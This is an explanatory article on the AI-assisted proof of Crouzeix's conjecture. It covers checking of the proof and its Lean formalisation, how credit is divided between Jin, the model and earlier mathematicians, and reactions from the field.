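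Later work by other mathematicians is at least as reassuring. Åhag and colleagues extended Jin's sampling to several variables, which would have been hard if the original had a gap. Lorist and Schwenninger proved the same theorem by a different argument. *Update to: Spectral sets: Numerical range and beyond* (2026), a follow-up to a 2019 paper by Crouzeix and Greenbaum, cites both proofs.

### Four versions and no journal yet

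Jin posted the fourth version on 7 August, eleven days after the first. By then the paper also gave exact constants for rings, ellipses, pairs of discs and a generalised numerical range, among other things. The published accounts of the checking are about Crouzeix's conjecture, so they are not evidence that all these additional results are correct. At least one has separate support, because Lorist and Schwenninger derive the constant 2 for the ring from their own lemma.

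The fourth version is still labeled "not peer-reviewed", and no journal seems to have published the proof since. Looi, writing at the end of October, cites both Jin's paper and Lorist and Schwenninger's as preprints. Three months is a short time for a mathematics journal, so the delay is no sign of trouble. A referee could still improve the paper, for example by asking Jin to separate the main proof from the long discussion after it.

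### What the Lean version adds

Jin's repository includes a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks such a proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic and a short list of axioms. The fourth version of the preprint does not mention Lean. A week after it appeared, IT之家 reported that there was a Lean version, accompanied by a report on its axioms.

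Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof and mark it with the placeholder "sorry". The axiom report, which lists the axioms a theorem depends on, shows any such gap as an extra axiom. An ordinary proof needs at most three standard axioms, so a reader can rule out gaps of this kind in a few seconds.

Neither IT之家 nor the commentary from Washington University in St. Louis, which calls Jin's Lean version a formal verification, specifies which statement it proves. It could be the inequality for polynomials of matrices, the one for holomorphic functions, or the one for operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

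The kernel does not check whether a theorem's statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone typed the numerical range of p(A) instead of the numerical range of A, so that the theorem said ‖p(A)‖ is at most twice the largest absolute value in that region. Lean would accept a proof, but the theorem would be a textbook exercise. Any matrix T equals H + iK, where H and K are Hermitian (equal to their own conjugate transposes), and neither H nor K has a norm above the largest value of |x\*Tx| over unit vectors x. The norm of T is therefore at most twice that value. A person still has to read the definitions and the final statement, though that is far less work than reading the whole proof.

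Luo's *Two Boundary-Certificate Proofs of the Crouzeix Theorem* has two sets of Lean files, each of which checks the theorem for polynomials and for rational functions without poles on the numerical range. OpenAI's Lean proof of the complete version, from October, also covers the original conjecture, because a single polynomial is a one-by-one grid. Accepting the theorem therefore no longer depends on Jin's files or on anyone's reading of his preprint.

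### Townsend and Greenbaum's essay

Most of the public story comes from "The Neurosurgery Resident Who Proved Crouzeix's Conjecture", an essay Townsend and Greenbaum wrote for *SIAM News*. Weisstein cites a copy on Townsend's website, and China Newsweek said on 2 September that the essay was still awaiting publication in the newsletter. Townsend and Greenbaum report in the essay that they and Crouzeix checked the proof independently. The Washington University commentator highlights their description of the decisive step, in which careful sampling reduces the problem to a surprisingly simple positivity condition.

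In their title, they credit Jin with proving the conjecture. In the closing paragraphs, which Kottke reproduces, they marvel at an AI system "contributing the decisive idea in a proof of a major conjecture". Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement over credit is mostly about which should come first.

They expect more people from outside the profession to make major contributions with the help of AI, while experts continue to do most of the checking. They also doubt whether universities can absorb the results that may be coming. They predict a golden age of results in applied mathematics, but think applied mathematicians' jobs may be about to change dramatically.

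### Dividing the credit

Crouzeix told China Newsweek that the advance was mainly due to AI. He also stressed that Jin understood the conjecture, probably to counter the idea that Jin had merely pressed a button. Someone who did not understand it would have found it hard to tell a finished proof from the flawed ones ChatGPT had been giving Townsend, or to answer Townsend's questions afterwards.

O'Loughlin gives more of the credit to earlier mathematicians. He compared the full proof to a ten-piece jigsaw puzzle in which earlier researchers had placed nine pieces and AI added the last. After reading Jin's proof, he realised how close people had already been, and he thought they might have proved the conjecture within five years without AI.

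The mathematics supports his view. The kernel goes back to 1999, the companions to Crouzeix's own work, and the inequality that Jin samples is classical. But the number of existing pieces doesn't show how hard each one was to find. Specialists had the other nine from 2017, and for nine years nobody found the tenth. At an operator theory conference of more than 300 people in Quebec City in early August, O'Loughlin found general agreement that the conjecture would probably not have been proved that summer without AI. This roughly fits his own estimate. The model may have saved mathematicians a few years, but they could eventually have found the proof without it.

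Jin's effect on the date was much smaller. Lorist and Schwenninger already had their key observation when he posted his proof, and their own paper came out eight days later. If Jin had never tried, the theorem would probably have arrived then. (They learned of his work on 28 July, which may have made them hurry, so it could have taken somewhat longer.)

Mathematicians, however, normally credit the first person to publish a correct proof, even if a rival was a week behind. By that rule the theorem is Jin's. He chose the problem, adapted the brief, recognised what the model had produced, wrote it up and took responsibility for it. He also disclosed the model's part from the first version onwards; readers could not otherwise have known that the best idea in the paper was not his.

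He has since described a broader role for the model. In *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set*, he credits ChatGPT with one idea and help on the text. For *Rigidity at the Extremal Crouzeix Constant*, which came five weeks after the first proof, he used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, through OpenAI's programming tool Codex, to develop the proof, write the Lean version and edit the text. He again published the record of the conversations.

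Weisstein probably gives the fairest short statement of credit. After crediting Crouzeix and Palencia with the previous bound, he writes that Jin gave the proof, "with the key argument generated by GPT-5.6 Sol". The Washington University commentator would also list in such statements which steps a person has verified independently. He suggests that researchers do this on a CV or in a job talk too, without waiting for journals to make rules.

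### Two proofs in eight days

Schwenninger gives the model less credit for his own proof than Crouzeix gives it for Jin's. He told ter Denge, in *UT researcher cracks 20-year-old maths problem*, that ChatGPT had not actually solved the problem. In his view, it complemented the work by pointing to a path that fitted what he and his colleagues had already guessed.

He had been collecting those guesses for about ten years. As a postdoc at a conference in San José, he was playing with formulas in his hotel room instead of preparing a talk when he saw a much simpler way to get the 2.414 bound. Other insights followed over the next nine years, and he gives his doctoral student Jens de Vries a good share of the credit. In July, Lorist showed him ChatGPT results that matched them.

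Their paper describes these results more exactly. The key observation was that one error term stays below the same limit for every power of f. This gave a preliminary result, from which they abstracted their lemma. They then worked out the final proof and checked it themselves.

| Part of the work | Jin's proof | Lorist and Schwenninger's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | a general brief, with no known mathematical hint | the 2017 proof and years of their own research |
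| New idea | the sample points, from the model | a common limit for all powers, from exchanges with the model |
| First full argument | the model, as far as anyone knows | the two authors |
| Final text | Jin, with the model's help | the two authors |
| First checks | agents within the run; Jin's own checks are not documented | the two authors |

The timing is strong evidence that the model mattered. The first proof came nine years, or roughly 3,300 days, after the 2017 bound. If two unrelated proofs had each been equally likely to appear on any of those days, the chance of them appearing within eight days of each other would have been about 1 in 200. A common cause is much more plausible, and the obvious candidate is the release of GPT-5.6 Sol earlier that month.

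Jin's success shows that a user did not need a mathematics degree to get a proof of this conjecture. But the two cases also suggest that training helps people see what the rest of their field needs. The specialists found a shorter argument and a lemma that both Badea and colleagues and Jin himself had built on within a month. Jin's method has also led to further work, though, in Åhag's work on the complete version.

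Two cases can't show how much training raises the chance of success. Suppose 1,000 amateurs and five specialists tried the conjecture on the new model that July, and one person in each group succeeded. Training would then have made success 200 times as likely. If only five amateurs had tried, it would have made no difference. Nobody knows how many people in each group tried. The two attempts also differed in the model version, the instructions and the amount of human steering, so even known success rates wouldn't separate the effect of training from the effects of those differences.

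Luo's case doesn't settle the matter either, because he published four weeks after Jin, when anyone could read two working proofs. He studied computer science and used to research language processing at Tsinghua University, so he was also an outsider. By his account, GPT-5.6 Sol helped propose, refine and check both of his routes, including several key ideas, while he chose the direction and verified the mathematics.

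### What mathematicians make of it

The Washington University commentary has no byline, but it is in the web directory of Brett Wick, a mathematician there, so he probably wrote it. He divides open problems into those that need a new theory and those where the ideas exist but nobody has combined them correctly, and he thinks AI search suits the second kind. Good candidates have a precise target, several equivalent formulations, many nearly sufficient results and intermediate claims that are easy to refute. He expects mathematicians to spend more of their time choosing such problems, directing searches and deciding which of their results matter. He wants supervisors to go through these criteria with students before the students settle on a dissertation topic.

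The list comes largely from a single success, and almost any problem looks ripe once someone has solved it. Wick warns against extrapolating from one case. The complete version of the conjecture is a useful test. It presumably looked less ripe, since neither of the first two proofs extended to it directly. Schwenninger said that AI would not yet be able to solve another remaining variant, almost certainly this one. OpenAI's first proof of it is dated 23 September, seven weeks after his own paper. If specialists of his standing can't tell which problems are within reach, a student with a checklist will probably struggle too. Small trial runs on several problems, which Wick also recommends, seem a better guide.

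Greenbaum is more concerned with reputations. She told China Newsweek that mathematicians used to make their names by solving long-standing problems, and that this may change if AI does most of the work in a proof. But solving problems was never the only way to make a name. Crouzeix proved his conjecture only for 2×2 matrices, yet he is still the person most associated with it because he asked the right question and guessed the right number. More mathematicians could build reputations by posing good conjectures, or by turning a machine's proof into something others can use. That is less comforting for doctoral students, because they have had little time to do either and used to be able to show their ability by proving one hard theorem.

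Checking proofs is the more immediate burden. Fortune (2026), reporting on the AI result on the Jacobian conjecture a week before Jin's preprint, observed that a model has no reputation to lose by being wrong. A human author who sends out a bad proof of a famous conjecture damages their reputation, which keeps the number of such proofs down. Townsend spent several hours on one step of Jin's paper, and other experts then repeated the work. They could hardly do that for hundreds of papers a month. Wick expects junior researchers to suffer first, because they would wait longest for referees to read their work.

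Lean is the best answer to this, and a fairly good one. In the Jacobian case, the Lean specialist Kevin Buzzard told Fortune that the proof had passed the checker by the time he woke up. If authors routinely supplied Lean files, referees could concentrate on whether the statement is the right one and whether the result is interesting. But a Lean file doesn't explain a proof. O'Loughlin still had to read Luo's paper to judge that it contained little new.

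The angriest response is Quantum Calculus' *Crouzeix-Conjecture has fallen*. The post is also unsigned, but the blog belongs to Oliver Knill, a Harvard mathematician, so he very likely wrote it. It calls the conjecture a beautiful problem "now reduced to junk" and compares AI to a cancer that eats such problems away, but concedes that people can still digest and verify this proof.

The mathematics in Knill's post is careless. He defines the spectral norm through the eigenvalues, a definition that fails for non-normal matrices. In his example he gives the norm of p(A) as about 54.5, but that is the size of its largest eigenvalue, and the norm is about 65. He also guesses that conformal maps drew Jin to the problem, but Jin told Townsend that ultrasound did. None of this affects his complaint that people have lost something they enjoyed working on.

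Crouzeix, who had the most to lose in that sense, was delighted. The proof also opened up new questions, such as which matrices need the full factor of 2, but AI helped to answer that one within weeks and proved the complete version soon after. People who liked the subject for its slow, open problems therefore have fewer of them than they had in July.

Schwenninger had gone to Quebec City to lecture on the failed attempts to prove the conjecture, but changed his talk that week to present a proof. He found the atmosphere strange, because people were pleased about the result but wary of AI and afraid of becoming redundant. He does not expect mathematicians to become redundant quickly, though he said it was a little like the end of an era when they could sit and think quietly about such problems.

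O'Loughlin, a postdoctoral researcher, had worked on the conjecture for five years. In 2025 he still thought he was probably better than AI at solving mathematical problems, but he no longer thinks so. He now uses ChatGPT in his research and expects mathematicians who can't use AI to be left behind.
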